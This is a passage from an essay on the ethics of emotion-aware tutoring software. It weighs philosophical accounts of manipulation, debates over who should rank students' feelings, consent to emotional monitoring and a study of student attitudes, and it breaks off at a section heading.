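In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to whatever matters most. A manipulator tries to move somebody further from these ideals, as Iago does when he stirs up Othello's jealousy over a faithful wife.

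For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on the ideals the influencer accepts for the other person. He compares this with lying. A man who says what he believes isn't lying, even if he is wrong. Similarly, a man who tries to make his friend as angry as he thinks she should be isn't manipulating her, even if she has nothing to be angry about, though he may deserve criticism for other reasons. Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* keeps the idea of leading people astray, defining manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes.

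On Noggle's 1996 account, no method is manipulative in itself. If a therapist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that the patient thinks she has reason to have, Noggle calls this therapy. Designers of emotional interventions can easily defend themselves on this account, since most of them sincerely believe that students would be better off less bored.

### Five test cases

The table applies these definitions to five interventions. The answers are inferences, because the accounts concern people in general, not tutoring software.

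| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Away from the standard (Noggle, 1996) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example for a confused student | No | No | No |
| Music for a bored student | Not if she can tell why it is playing | Only if it is meant to affect what she decides | Only if the designer thinks her boredom is justified |
| Character who says "I get frustrated too" | Yes, if she takes it as sincere | Only if it is meant to affect what she decides | Yes, if the designer wants her to believe it |
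| False heartbeat | Yes | Only if it is meant to affect what she decides | Yes |
| Characters who contradict each other | Yes, unless she knows they are acting | No | Probably not |

When a tutoring system shows a worked example to a student who has just made the same mistake twice, she can guess why it appeared and think about what it shows. If the system showed it because a webcam detected her frown, she may not know that, and she may mind, but her objection would mostly be to the webcam rather than the example.

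The accounts begin to differ over music. On Sunstein's definition, whether music manipulates a student depends largely on whether she has a decision to make. An adult who could log off has one, so music that keeps her at her desk may be manipulative. A 13-year-old who has to stay until the bell can't decide to leave, so the same music seems more like lunch with a friend. But it would be odd if having less freedom made a student harder to manipulate. The 13-year-old does still decide how hard to try, which makes the result somewhat less odd.

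On Noggle's account, whether relieving a student's boredom is manipulative depends on whether she is right to be bored. Boredom can be a sign that the work is too easy or pointless. If the designers know that the exercises are badly chosen and add music so that she won't notice, they are hiding something she should know. If they think the exercises are worth doing, they are trying to help.

**Simulated empathy.** Suppose an animated companion tells the fractions student, "I get frustrated with these too." A scripted cartoon doesn't get frustrated, so the sentence is false if she takes it literally. Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* quotes a definition of a lie as a statement made by someone who doesn't believe it but intends someone else to. The cartoon has no beliefs, so only the person who wrote the line could be lying, and that depends on how the writer expected students to take it.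 A teenager probably hears it as she would a line from a film character, but a six-year-old may well believe that the character gets frustrated.

A kind purpose doesn't necessarily excuse a lie. Sunstein retells a story from the philosopher John Rawls, who heard a pastor tell troops in the Second World War that God was aiming their bullets and protecting them from the enemy's. Rawls, then a soldier, was furious because he assumed the pastor knew this was false and said it to comfort them. Sunstein calls it a form of fraud. He is less sure about his own mother, who hid a fatal diagnosis from his father. A cartoon's fib about fractions is trivial next to either, and it is easy to avoid. The cartoon could say "Lots of people find these frustrating," which is true and probably comforts a student nearly as well.

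Simulated empathy also raises the problem of whose intention counts. For Susser and colleagues, influence is manipulative only if somebody means it to be hidden, and Noggle's 1996 account depends entirely on what the influencer is trying to do. If a developer tells a language model to be empathetic and it produces "I get frustrated too", nobody chose that sentence. But the developer can read the transcripts, and leaving the behaviour in place after seeing it is a choice. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes manipulation as sometimes hidden but always careless. A developer who rewards a tutor for cheerful students and never checks how it cheers them up seems careless.

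There is more agreement about false heartbeats than the table suggests. Somebody has deliberately given the learner a false belief about her own body, and she can't allow for an influence she doesn't know about. Only Sunstein's exception for moods might permit this, and that seems to be a fault in applying the exception so widely. The deception may also be unnecessary. Since the fast and slow heartbeats worked equally well, a designer could try an honestly labelled recording of a heartbeat or some other steady sound.

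The accounts differ most on staged contradictions. Learners in the research-methods game didn't know that the characters' disagreement had a purpose, so it was manipulation on the hidden-influence account. But the game easily passes Sunstein's test, because the characters also asked the learner to judge between them, which is a direct appeal to reflection.

Whether this is manipulation on Noggle's account is less clear, because the designers wanted learners to doubt a true claim for a few minutes and understand it better afterwards. The answer depends on whether the standard applies to the whole conversation or minute by minute, since the designers led learners away from the truth before leading them towards it. Confusion is at least a fitting response, since two apparent experts really are disagreeing. The related experiment in which the tutor told learners that their correct answers were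 wrong is harder to defend, because the designers wanted them to believe something false.

A tutor could keep most of the benefit by announcing at the start that the characters will sometimes be wrong, because learners would still have to work out which one is wrong and when. In this case the accounts differ over something a designer can change by adding that announcement.

### The objection and the replies

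The general objection to steering doesn't depend on heartbeats or cartoons. It can be set out as an argument:

1. A tutor that steers picks what a student sees in order to produce a feeling, so that she will work in the way its designers want.
2. It often does this without telling her, and without giving her a reason that she could weigh and reject.
3. Influencing people in ways that they can't notice or weigh is manipulation.
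4. Manipulating someone is wrong unless there is a good enough justification.
5. So steering students in this way is wrong unless there is a good enough justification.

Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, sets out two reasons why manipulation needs a justification. The Kantian reason is that it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The welfarist reason is that it replaces their choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about their lives. Sunstein also insists on separating whether something is manipulation from whether it is justified. Defenders of steering students' emotions can therefore either deny that it is manipulation or admit that it is and argue that students gain enough from it.

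#### Teachers do this every day

Good teachers also steer students' emotions, and they rarely say why. They tell a joke when a class is losing energy, praise a nervous student a bit more than the work deserves, and save the hard problem for after lunch. If steering by software is manipulation, much of ordinary teaching must be too. Most people would sooner reject a definition of manipulation that covers both than condemn these teachers.

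People's expectations of a role also matter. Sunstein points out that everybody knows what advertisements are for and interprets them accordingly, whereas different norms apply to governments. Students know that teachers try to keep them interested, so a student who found out that the joke was deliberate would hardly feel betrayed.

Critics can accept all of this and still object to tutoring software, partly because it can affect far more students than a teacher can. Yeung notes that a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, whereas Facebook can change what millions of people see at once. Suppose a teacher wrongly believes that frustrated children should always have easier work, and this holds back three of the 30 children in her class, who will have a different teacher next year. If a company builds the same belief into a tutor with a million users, and it harms the same proportion,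 it holds back 100,000.

Another difference is that a student can't see what a tutoring system has recorded about her, what it has inferred, or what it does with the result, whereas she can watch her teacher's face as easily as the teacher can watch hers. Susser and colleagues describe a leaked 2017 Facebook document that, according to an Australian newspaper, explained how the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook said the newspaper's report was misleading and that it didn't offer tools to target people this way. A tutoring system makes the same kind of inference for a better purpose, but the student has to trust that this is its purpose.

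The tutor has more records, but the student has a much better idea of how she feels, and frustration alarms can easily be wrong four times out of five. Sunstein says that a welfarist should have no complaint about an imagined manipulator who knows everything, makes no mistakes and cares only about other people's welfare. Affect detectors make too many mistakes for a tutor to fit that description.

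Students can also argue with a teacher. If she offers help too soon, a student can say, "I'm not stuck, I'm thinking," and she can back off or explain why she stepped in. Most older tutoring systems had no way to receive such an objection. A tutor built on a language model can discuss it at length, which is an improvement, but the discussion may change nothing if the model has a hidden instruction to motivate anyone who looks unhappy. Students need to be able to change what the tutor does as well as talk about it.

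These differences weaken the comparison with teachers but don't invalidate it. They also suggest that the comparison fits best when the software gives the teacher information and leaves the response to her.

#### No design is emotionally neutral

One defense of steering is that a tutor will affect students' emotions whatever its designer intends. It has to show some problem next, even if it picks one at random, just as a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, where people are more likely to choose it. On this view, designers who steer are only choosing deliberately what would otherwise happen by accident.

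The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with a story about a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other. One passenger, on his way to a job interview, notices a rival for the same job and deliberately bumps him out of the door as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the deliberate bump.

The story shows that inevitability alone can't justify an influence, but it doesn't show that deliberate influence is wrong. The man on the subway meant to harm his rival. If he had bumped someone out of the way of a falling suitcase, nobody would complain. So a designer who argues that influencing emotions is inevitable still has to explain which feelings she is aiming at and why. The argument does rule out telling designers to leave emotions alone, because a passage that infuriates most of its readers will still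 infuriate them if the designer ignores their reaction.

#### Children aren't fully autonomous yet

Much of the objection to manipulation assumes an adult who can run her own life. Parents distract toddlers, turn tidying up into a race and present bedtime as a treat. Sunstein accepts that children have a weaker objection to being manipulated, and that parents manipulate young children all the time, partly for their good. But he says children's autonomy and dignity still set limits.

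This reply doesn't apply to adult learners, including the undergraduates and military cadets in several of the trials. It is also weaker for a 13-year-old than for a toddler. The welfarist case for leaving people alone is that they know their own situation best. A 13-year-old probably isn't the best judge of whether she will need fractions, but she is still the best judge of whether she is bored. The argument for paternalism is therefore stronger for choosing what she studies than for overruling her account of how she feels.

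Unlike cafeterias, schools also have a duty to help children become people who can direct themselves. Richter describes the puzzle this creates, the "pedagogical paradox" of how someone can become autonomous under another person's guidance. He argues that behaviourists avoid the puzzle only because they have no place for the learner's autonomy. If he is right, a child who isn't yet autonomous should be helped to practise making decisions, and her lack of autonomy can't also be a standing permission to make them for her.

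A student needs to practise managing frustration. A tutor that quietly switches to an easier problem whenever she gets annoyed may get her through the lesson but leave her no better at coping with the next hard problem. Or it may give her enough early success to become confident. Most of the trials lasted between half an hour and a few weeks, which is too short to show which happens. Richter thinks software can support autonomy if it helps students set goals and follow their progress, or questions their arguments as a Socratic teacher would. A tutor could apply this to feelings by asking a frustrated student what she wants to try next.

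#### Calming someone can restore her judgement

When a person is too upset to reason, it is hard to maintain that influence must appeal to reason to be respectful. Noggle draws on the idea that an emotion limits what people notice and which options they consider. A student who is panicking about failing may not take in a good hint about denominators. If a calm voice or a short break lets her read it, an influence that didn't appeal to her reason has helped her to reason.

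This seems to me the best of the replies, but it only applies to feelings that get in the way of thinking. Suppose the fractions student correctly types 5/6 for 1/2 + 1/3, but a fault in the program marks it wrong. She's annoyed, with good reason, and a soothing message would turn her attention away from the fault. If the designers knew about the fault and sent the message anyway, it would be manipulation even on Noggle's lenient account. A student bored by pointless exercises also has good reason to feel that way. Designers who rely on this reply therefore have to know why a student is upset or bored.

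### What would make steering acceptable

Each account suggests a way for designers to avoid manipulating students, and these ways differ enough that a careful designer would want to use them all.

- **Disclose it.** On the hidden-influence account, students should be able to tell roughly why something has appeared. A plain explanation at the start of term, with a "why am I seeing this?" button for later, may be enough, since nobody has to know the psychology in detail. The explanation has to give the real purpose. "To help you learn" won't do if the aim is to increase the time that students spend on the product.
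- **Give reasons.** Disclosure isn't enough for Sunstein, who argues that being open about manipulation doesn't justify it. Telling people about subliminal advertising wouldn't help them to deliberate. The message itself should contain something to think about.
- **Let the student refuse.** Sunstein does think that consent can justify manipulation, and gives the example of an alcoholic who asks his wife to use any technique that she can think of. A student might similarly ask her tutor to pester her when she drifts off. That only counts as her choice if she can also turn it off.
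- **Address the cause.** On Noggle's account, the designers should be aiming at a feeling that they honestly think suits the facts. If a student is frustrated because the task is unfair, they should fix the task. If she is frustrated because she has misjudged how close she is to the answer, they can tell her how close she is.
- **Let the student correct it.** None of the three definitions strictly requires this. The case for it comes from the detectors, which are often wrong, and from the fact that a sincere designer can be wrong too without manipulating anybody.

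The tutor could do most of this with one message to the fractions student: "You've paused for a while. If you're stuck, you could check your answer, because 2/5 is smaller than the 1/2 you started with. Would you like an example, or more time?" The message makes no claim about her feelings that could be false, and she can say no. It may also calm her, which would be unobjectionable on any of the three accounts.

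#### If disclosure weakens the effect

Yeung imagines a cafeteria that tells customers, in a notice at the door, that it puts the healthier food at the front to make them more likely to choose it. The notice removes the secrecy, but she expects it to make the arrangement less effective, and she quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's remark that such techniques "work best in the dark". This is a prediction, and she cites no experiment comparing a cafeteria with and without such a notice.

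Telling students why they are getting a message could make it less effective. Suppose that a message gets 60 out of 100 frustrated students working again without an explanation, but only 50 with one (both numbers are invented). Leaving out the explanation would help ten more students, but the designer would be hiding her purpose from all 100. Someone who cares only about results might accept that, particularly if the ten would otherwise give up maths, while someone who thinks students are entitled to know why software is trying to influence their feelings would include the explanation anyway. Since most effects have been small, the difference may often be too small to detect.

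Disclosure will also weaken some interventions more than others. A worked example should teach just as well when the student knows why it is there, but a false heartbeat will stop working if its effect depends on her believing it is her own. Designers could use this as a rough test, and be suspicious of anything that stops working once students understand it. The test is only rough because some harmless things, such as jokes, also stop working when explained. Researchers could measure the effect of disclosure by explaining the intervention to a randomly chosen half of the students in a trial, then comparing the two groups' feelings and test scores.

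## Who decides which feelings are preferable

Somebody would still have to rank the feelings even if a school explained its tutor fully, got every student's agreement and let anyone switch the emotional features off. iTalk2Learn can't select the message most likely to improve a child's state until its designers decide that flow is better than confusion. Similarly, when a recommender balances learning against mood, a person has to decide how much weight to give each.

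### Three standards

Designers can rank feelings by how much they help a student learn, by how good they are for her wellbeing, or by how well they fit the situation. Most research on these tutors ranks them by learning. Wellbeing means how her life goes for her, now and later, whether or not her marks improve. A feeling fits if it represents the situation accurately, so fear fits a charging dog but not a sleeping one, however useful or unpleasant the fear is.

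In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2018) explains fit through anger at injustice. People often tell victims of injustice that anger will only hurt their cause. Srinivasan grants for the sake of argument that it usually does, but replies that the anger can still be apt. Anger is apt only if somebody really has done wrong, the angry person knows about it and is angry for that reason, and the anger is in proportion to the wrong.

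Boredom could pass a similar test if the lesson offers the student nothing worth her attention, she has seen enough of it to know this, and she is bored for that reason rather than because she slept badly. Her boredom would also have to be with this worksheet, not with maths as a whole.

Now suppose the student has learned to add fractions, but the program still gives her twelve more sums of the same kind. She is bored, although the extra practice will make her slightly faster in Friday's test.

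| Standard | Best state for her | What the tutor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Engaged concentration | Turn the sums into a race |
| Wellbeing | Relaxed or cheerful | Play music and let her take her time |
| Fit | Bored | Accept the boredom and let her skip the sums |

Skipping the sums would probably be good for her wellbeing too, though she would be a little slower on Friday. If the program won't let her skip them, someone has to decide whether she should work hard at a pointless worksheet, enjoy herself, or recognize that it is pointless.

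Trials can show which feelings go with learning, and students can report on their own wellbeing, at least for now. But to judge whether a feeling is a fitting response to a lesson, somebody has to decide whether the lesson is any good, which an affect detector can't do. Ecclestone, a professor of education, makes a related complaint about schools in an article on character education and behavioural science. She argues that people who treat wellbeing as a set of behaviours to measure end up imposing psychological interventions without asking what wellbeing is.

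Srinivasan gives the example of an unfaithful lover who tells his partner not to get angry because it will only make him cheat more. He may be right about the effect, but he hasn't addressed whether the anger is justified. Similarly, a designer who answers a complaint about pointless sums by saying that boredom lowers test scores hasn't addressed whether the complaint is justified. Assigning twelve unnecessary sums is a very small wrong, so it may be reasonable to put usefulness first here, but the designer still needs to argue for doing so.

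### Boredom as a complaint about the lesson

If the tutor cheers up a student who is bored by a bad lesson, the lesson stays bad and nobody finds out. Kevin Gary, who wrote *Why Boredom Matters*, says boredom can also show students what truly interests them if someone teaches them how to respond to it (*Valparaiso professor defends boredom in education*, The Hillsdale Collegian, 2022).

The philosophers Archer and Mills make a similar point about anger in *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation*, where they use a version of Gross's scheme to examine how victims of oppression might calm themselves. A woman whose colleagues make sexist jokes could think about something else. She would feel less angry, but she would also notice less of what was going on and find it harder to challenge. A dull worksheet is far less serious than oppression, but music works on a bored student in the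 same way, by drawing her attention away from what bores her.

Designers can reply that the same data could help them improve the lesson. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation saw data on facial expressions and eye movements as a way to improve teaching materials, according to the Digital Futures Commission's *Automated empathy in education*, a 2022 essay on software that reads feelings. The detector can also be much less accurate for this use. As an invented example, suppose it flags 60% of bored students and wrongly flags 25% of the others, and 1,000 students read each page.

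- On an ordinary page, 100 students are bored. The detector flags 60 of them and 225 others, or 285 in all.
- On a bad page, 500 are bored. It flags 300 of them and 125 others, or 425 in all.

Most of the flags on the ordinary page are wrong, so most messages to flagged students would go to the wrong people. But the gap between 285 and 425 is easy to see, and an editor could read the page.

Someone who learns that a page bored its readers would still have to work out why. In Chinese classrooms that tried emotion-reading systems, neither teachers nor students liked them, partly because the results gave teachers so little to act on. According to the Digital Futures Commission essay, a teacher who learns that a class stopped paying attention doesn't know whether the content or the delivery was boring. In ASSISTments, boredom was most common on the material that students knew least, so the page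 may even be fine, and many of the bored readers may have needed an earlier lesson.

The reply works only if somebody rewrites the material that bores students. Rewriting a unit takes an author and an editor several days, while a cheerful message costs a company almost nothing. A school could ask its supplier which pages bored the most students last year and what the supplier did about each one.

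### Practice at managing feelings

Another objection is that students need to learn to handle boredom and frustration, and a tutor that always steps in deprives them of practice. *The challenge of boredom in education*, an essay on Gary's book, argues that schools now either make students endure boredom or distract them from it, and that neither helps them find lasting sources of meaning. Tes' *In praise of boredom* quotes a writer named Raposa, who says that people who avoid boredom develop habits of distraction, while those who heed it develop habits of attention. On this view, the technology that teachers use to hold students' attention could make inattention worse.

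Teachers already answer this in other subjects by giving support and then gradually withdrawing it. When the fractions student first gets frustrated, the tutor could suggest comparing 2/5 with 1/2. A few weeks later it could ask what she has tried before when she was stuck, and later still wait two minutes before saying anything. By the summer it might only ask her afterwards how she got through.

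None of the trials of emotional support described above tested this plan by reducing support in stages and then checking how students coped alone. The closest was the experiment with Casey, whose short emotional talk made no overall difference to how long children persisted with the puzzle, but one brief talk is a weak test of withdrawing support gradually over a year. The tutor would also have trouble detecting when to withdraw support, because a student who has calmed herself down may produce much the same log as one who has stopped caring.

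Withdrawal also addresses only part of Gary's argument. According to Veritas Journal's *Kevin H. Gary on Boredom*, he wants schools to teach students when to accept boredom as well as when and how to challenge it. A student who learns to sit patiently through every dull lesson learns only to accept boredom.

### One target for everybody

Detectors make more mistakes with some groups of students than with others. Even a perfect detector would leave another problem, because people differ in how they want to feel and in how they look when they are working well. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai and her colleagues have found that European Americans tend to value excitement more, and calm less, than Chinese people in Hong Kong do. Park and Kitayama (2018), in *Anger Expression and Health*, propose that even the link between expressing anger and health depends on culture. This research is not about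 tutoring software, but it gives designers reason to doubt that one ranking of feelings will serve students' wellbeing everywhere.

Rankings of emotions can also favour people with more power. Srinivasan notes that the ancient Greeks argued over whether free men should ever get angry but agreed that women and slaves should not. She describes how people still dismiss a woman's anger by calling her shrill, which turns attention from her reasons to her character. A school could unintentionally do something similar if its staff read one student's frustration as ambition and another's as a behaviour problem.

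For neurodivergent students, such as those with autism or ADHD, the problem is often that the software relies on outward signs of attention and emotion. GazeTutor told learners to look back at the screen when their eyes wandered. A student who listens better while looking at the floor would be interrupted repeatedly while concentrating. A sympathetic animated face may comfort one child but bother another who has to work hard to read faces. If the software also reports engagement to the teacher, a student who fidgets or looks away could be reported as disengaged.

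It would be better to compare each student with her own usual behaviour, and to let her change settings such as the sympathetic face, than to set a separate target for each culture or diagnosis. Group averages are a poor guide to a particular child, and she would have to disclose a diagnosis to get a tutor that suits her. The tutor could also monitor her work instead of her manner, since where she is looking matters little if her answers are improving.

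### Williamson on measuring mood

The objections so far concern what a tutor does to a student. The education researcher Ben Williamson is more worried about governments and companies, which he argues gain a new kind of control over schools once software measures students' feelings. He calls this control "psycho-informatic power" in *Moulding student emotions through computational psychology* (2017).

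His argument starts with social and emotional learning, which covers qualities such as self-control, perseverance and getting on with others. Bodies including the OECD and the World Economic Forum have promoted the view that these qualities can be measured and that schools can improve them. Companies then sell tools to measure them, and governments can use the results to judge schools. A school judged this way has to produce students who score well, so whoever designs the measure decides which feelings count as good.

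Williamson's main example is ClassDojo, an app in which teachers award children points for behaviour such as teamwork and persistence. More than 3 million teachers and 35 million children were using it by 2016, according to the Connected Learning Alliance's *Emotional Computing in Education* (2017). He also describes a World Economic Forum report recommending a wristband that detects stress and vibrates to prompt the wearer "to switch to a more positive response".

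Scoring students' moods also treats the student as the problem to be fixed. The Connected Learning Alliance's *Feeling Machines* (2015) makes this criticism of happiness apps, which hold individuals responsible for staying cheerful through welfare cuts and lasting disadvantage. If a student can't concentrate because her family may lose its home, a tutor can offer her a breathing exercise, which may help a little. If her concentration score then rose, a government that looked only at the score might think the problem was solved.

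Much of Williamson's evidence consists of policy papers, company claims and forecasts, which show what people hoped to do more than what they did. He writes that a 2015 American law, the Every Student Succeeds Act, obliged states to measure at least one "non-cognitive" aspect of learning. The law required only a measure of school quality or student success, and many states chose chronic absence. ClassDojo relies on teachers to notice behaviour and lets them change the categories, so it differs considerably from software that reads faces. The tutors in the trials also do not all push students towards cheerfulness, since Operation ARA was designed to confuse students.

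Defenders of measurement can add that a government finds it easier to ignore unhappy students if nobody counts them. That is a good reason to run anonymous surveys, but it doesn't require a mood score for each child or school. High stakes would also make such scores unreliable. According to the Digital Futures Commission essay, the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 found that students using one Chinese system pretended to be interested to earn rewards. Williamson's worry is therefore a strong argument for keeping estimates of feeling inside the lesson and out of school rankings, but a weaker one against a tutor that uses an estimate to choose a hint and then deletes it.

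### Engagement as a product

The word "engagement" causes some confusion because researchers use it for absorbed attention to a task, while companies often use it for time spent on a product. A student can spend an hour on a program without learning anything, or learn what she needs in ten minutes and leave.

Companies gain from longer visits if they charge by use or show investors how many hours students spend. Gary thinks producers generally have an interest in making people dread boredom, because people will then unthinkingly consume things to escape it. The Digital Futures Commission essay adds that a supplier can use students' emotional data to train software for other purposes, such as testing how people react to advertisements. A company might then profit from a child's emotional data even if she learned nothing from the lesson.

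The company's interests overlap with those of students and schools. A student who is bored enough to quit stops learning and stops bringing in money, and a school is unlikely to keep paying for software its students hate. These interests conflict when a slower lesson is more fun. In Zhang and colleagues' vocational-college trial, the emotion-aware group finished sooner and scored higher. A school would welcome that result, but a company that charged by the hour would lose more than a quarter of its income.

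Schools can reduce the incentive to maximize screen time when they buy tutoring systems. They could pay a fixed price per student, ask for test results per hour of use, and refuse any contract that rewards the supplier for screen time. A designer who ranks engaged concentration above boredom would then have less reason to care how long that concentration lasts.

### The case for educating feelings

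However, an hour of misery is bad for a child even if her marks don't suffer. Jane, one of the companions in Wayang Outpost, seems to have made three days of geometry less frustrating for some teenagers without helping them learn more. That would be a gain in wellbeing, and it's hard to see why it needs higher test scores to justify it.

Educators have also long held that people can learn to have appropriate feelings. Kristjánsson's *Aristotle, Emotions, and Education* (2007) defends Aristotle's version of this idea. Aristotle held that a good person feels anger, compassion or indignation for the right reasons, at the right time and to the right degree, and that children acquire these habits from other people before they can reason about them. Kristjánsson argues that experience shows that habits instilled by adults can grow into a capacity for critical thought, even though instilling them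 may seem a poor way to produce independent adults. Aristotle favours instilling these habits because he thinks they contribute to a flourishing life.

This supports shaping children's feelings, but not making them as pleasant as possible. Kristjánsson thinks the label "negative emotion" is confused because people use it for feelings that involve judging something to be bad, feelings that hurt, feelings that others disapprove of, and tendencies that are morally unjustifiable. People admire compassion even though it hurts and involves judging that something bad has happened, and they condemn pleasure at someone else's undeserved bad luck even though it feels good. MathBuddy's three categories of positive, neutral and negative can't capture these distinctions.

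Kristjánsson gives the example of a pupil who is devoted to her teacher but jealous, because she believes the teacher favours someone else. An adult who only wanted harmony would help her feel better. His Aristotelian would find out whether the teacher really has a favourite, and the pupil would adjust her feelings to the answer. For the same reason, he objects to Daniel Goleman's popular idea of emotional intelligence. A clever drug dealer could have all the skills it covers, such as recognising and managing his own feelings and reading other people's.

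Kristjánsson is writing about human teachers and moral emotions such as anger, so his argument only partly applies to boredom with fractions. A tutor that moves a student from frustration to concentration hasn't educated her feelings if she couldn't say what changed. It comes closer to doing so if it shows her that she is nearer the answer than she thought, because her frustration then eases for a reason she can understand.

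#### The objection to therapeutic education

Other educators want schools to do much less of this. In *The Dangerous Rise of Therapeutic Education*, a reissue of their earlier book, Hayes and Ecclestone (2019) argue that emotional interventions turn students into anxious, self-preoccupied people instead of resilient learners who want to know about the world. In *Stop this educational madness*, Ecclestone (2014) describes schools that took pupils out of lessons for a day so that "positive motivation" trainers could play them pop music and teach them positive thinking. She accepts that more people find education distressing, but thinks the belief that nearly everyone is emotionally vulnerable contributes to the distress. She thinks education should lead students to a world outside themselves.

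Her argument applies directly to a tutor that keeps asking about feelings. Wayang Outpost asked about every five minutes, which could easily teach a student to watch her mood instead of thinking about triangles. Open steering has this problem in particular, because explaining each emotional message is honest but may make the student more preoccupied with herself. Hiding the tutor's influence avoids drawing attention to her feelings, but it makes the tutor look manipulative.

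*Beyond the 'diminished self'* (2018), a reply to Ecclestone and Hayes, says their case depends on an opposition between thought and feeling, which it rejects. House and Loewenthal (2012), who are both therapists and academics, take a middle position in *The Rise of Therapeutic Education*. They think schools should care about children's emotional lives, mainly through good relationships with teachers. Loose guidelines might help, they say, but imposing emotional goals on individual children would be manipulation and even a betrayal of trust. A tutoring system's target emotional state looks very much like an imposed goal, especially when the student has no say in it.

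The dispute partly depends on whether students who get regular questions and messages about their feelings become more anxious over a school year than students who don't. Researchers could test this. Until the answer is known, a tutoring system can avoid much of the risk by talking about the work. A hint such as "Check 2/5 against 1/2" may relieve a student's frustration without asking her to examine it.

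### Who could set the ranking

Designers now usually decide which feelings a tutoring system should favor, if only by default. They know the research and how often their detector is wrong. But they see students as averages, and they work for the company that gains from engagement. They also tend to prefer states that their software can measure, and no detector measures whether a student is right to be bored.

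A teacher knows the student and the lesson, and Hernández and colleagues built their version of Prime Climb so that teachers or schools could set the balance between learning and feeling. But a student's boredom may reflect badly on the teacher's own lesson, and teachers with 30 children to manage have an understandable reason to rank calm above curiosity.

Parents know how their child behaves at home and what the family values, which gives them a strong claim to refuse an intervention. *Step outside the Rogerian circle*, a Times Higher Education review of Ecclestone and Hayes's book, says that the book invites parents to question the interventions that schools impose on their children. Parents have a weaker claim to adjust an intervention's settings, because they aren't present when it is used and some would choose whichever setting promised the highest marks.

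The student has the best evidence about how she feels, and she is the one who has to feel it. But at 13 she may well choose easy sums and music, and she can't know which kinds of difficulty will prove worthwhile. She could also be wrong about a lesson, as people often are about things they have just started to learn.

Unlike teachers or parents, a public authority can bind companies, and voters can remove the politicians in charge of it. However, it is the furthest from the classroom, and if it names a preferred feeling for every child, it will do what Williamson fears. Setting limits, such as a ban on ranking schools by mood, is safer for it than choosing targets.

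These weaknesses suggest splitting the decision among several people. Designers and teachers can say which states seem to help learning and show their evidence. Students, with their parents when they are young, can decide how much comfort they want and which kinds of message they dislike. Nobody can settle fit in advance, so the student needs a way to raise it during the lesson. For example, she might press a button marked "I can already do this". The tutor could then give her two harder sums and, if she gets both right, let her skip the remaining twelve.

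## Monitoring, consent and the law

A student can correct her tutor by pressing a button marked "I can already do this", but by then the software has been tracking her for a while. Steering depends on frequent estimates of her emotional state, since confusion often passes within a minute. If the system is designed to wait before helping a confused student, it has to track how long she has been confused, and after sending a message it has to check whether the message worked. One estimate every 20 seconds adds up to 120 in a 40-minute lesson, or roughly 18,000 in a school year with four maths lessons a week.

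Some of the fairer designs need even more data. To avoid mistaking fidgeting for boredom, a tutor can compare each student with her own usual behaviour, but it then has to keep a record of that behaviour. A tutor that waits for her to ask for help doesn't need to estimate her feelings, but it misses the students designers most want to reach, who give up quietly without asking.

A log-based detector can work entirely from the answers and hints that any tutoring software has to record, though it draws a new conclusion from them. The fractions student knows that the program marks her sums but may never guess that it also uses her mistakes to estimate whether she is bored.

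### Why consent is weak in a classroom

If a school asks a student for permission to monitor her emotions, her agreement means little unless she understands what she is agreeing to and can refuse without losing anything. A 13-year-old in a compulsory lesson may not be able to do either. Her parents can agree on her behalf, but she is the one the software will monitor.

In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor because a school there had tested face recognition to take attendance for 22 students. The school had asked for consent, but the authority held that consent couldn't justify the trial because students depend on their school. Although the case was about identifying students rather than reading their feelings, the reasoning applies equally to affect detectors.

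A student may also have to choose between being monitored and being taught worse, if the ordinary version of a tutor offers less help. For now she would lose little by refusing, because in trials most affect-aware tutors haven't taught measurably more than ordinary ones. But the same results give the school little reason to monitor anybody. If a future tutor taught much better, the case for monitoring would be stronger, and students who refused would lose more. A school could reduce this disadvantage by giving them the same exercises and the same hints on request, with the emotion estimates switched off.

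### What students say about monitoring

In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 132 Australian university students to imagine using tutors that monitored them. They recruited the students through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each student watched six videos showing an on-screen learning task. In the first two, the system offered either a hint or a visit from a teacher, and the researchers did not explain how it detected that help was needed. In the other four, they disclosed that the system was either tracking the student's gaze to detect attention or reading her face to detect emotion, and it again offered a hint or a teacher. After each video, the students rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

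Students liked the hints fairly well until they learned about the sensing. The table gives average ratings for four of the statements, with the two kinds of sensing combined.

| Statement | Hint, sensing not mentioned | Hint, with sensing | Teacher, sensing not mentioned | Teacher, with sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It could make learning easier | 3.91 | 2.88 | 3.29 | 2.23 |
| I would control my own pace | 3.59 | 2.58 | 2.48 | 1.86 |
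| I feel anxious about using it | 2.22 | 3.93 | 3.84 | 4.50 |
| Being observed is uncomfortable | 2.56 | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.55 |

Across hints and teachers together, disclosure made the ratings significantly worse on eleven of the twelve statements. The exception was the statement about whether the system would help so much that students wouldn't really learn.

Han and colleagues expected students to mind gaze tracking less than face reading, but found no significant difference on any statement. Anxiety averaged 4.24 for gaze and 4.19 for faces. Their statistical test treats every rating as coming from a different person, which can hide small differences when the same people rate everything. However, no gap was larger than 0.15 points, so any difference a better test detected would still be small.

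A visit from a teacher, with no mention of sensing, made students about as anxious as a hint from a system that was monitoring them (3.84 and 3.93). Twenty-five students wrote about embarrassment or being judged by others, and one feared that classmates would see who was struggling. These students least liked having the response left to a teacher, although that arrangement makes steering more like ordinary teaching. Han and colleagues suggest that the software could alert the student privately first and let the student decide whether to call the teacher, or give the teacher only class-wide figures.

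#### How students ranked their concerns

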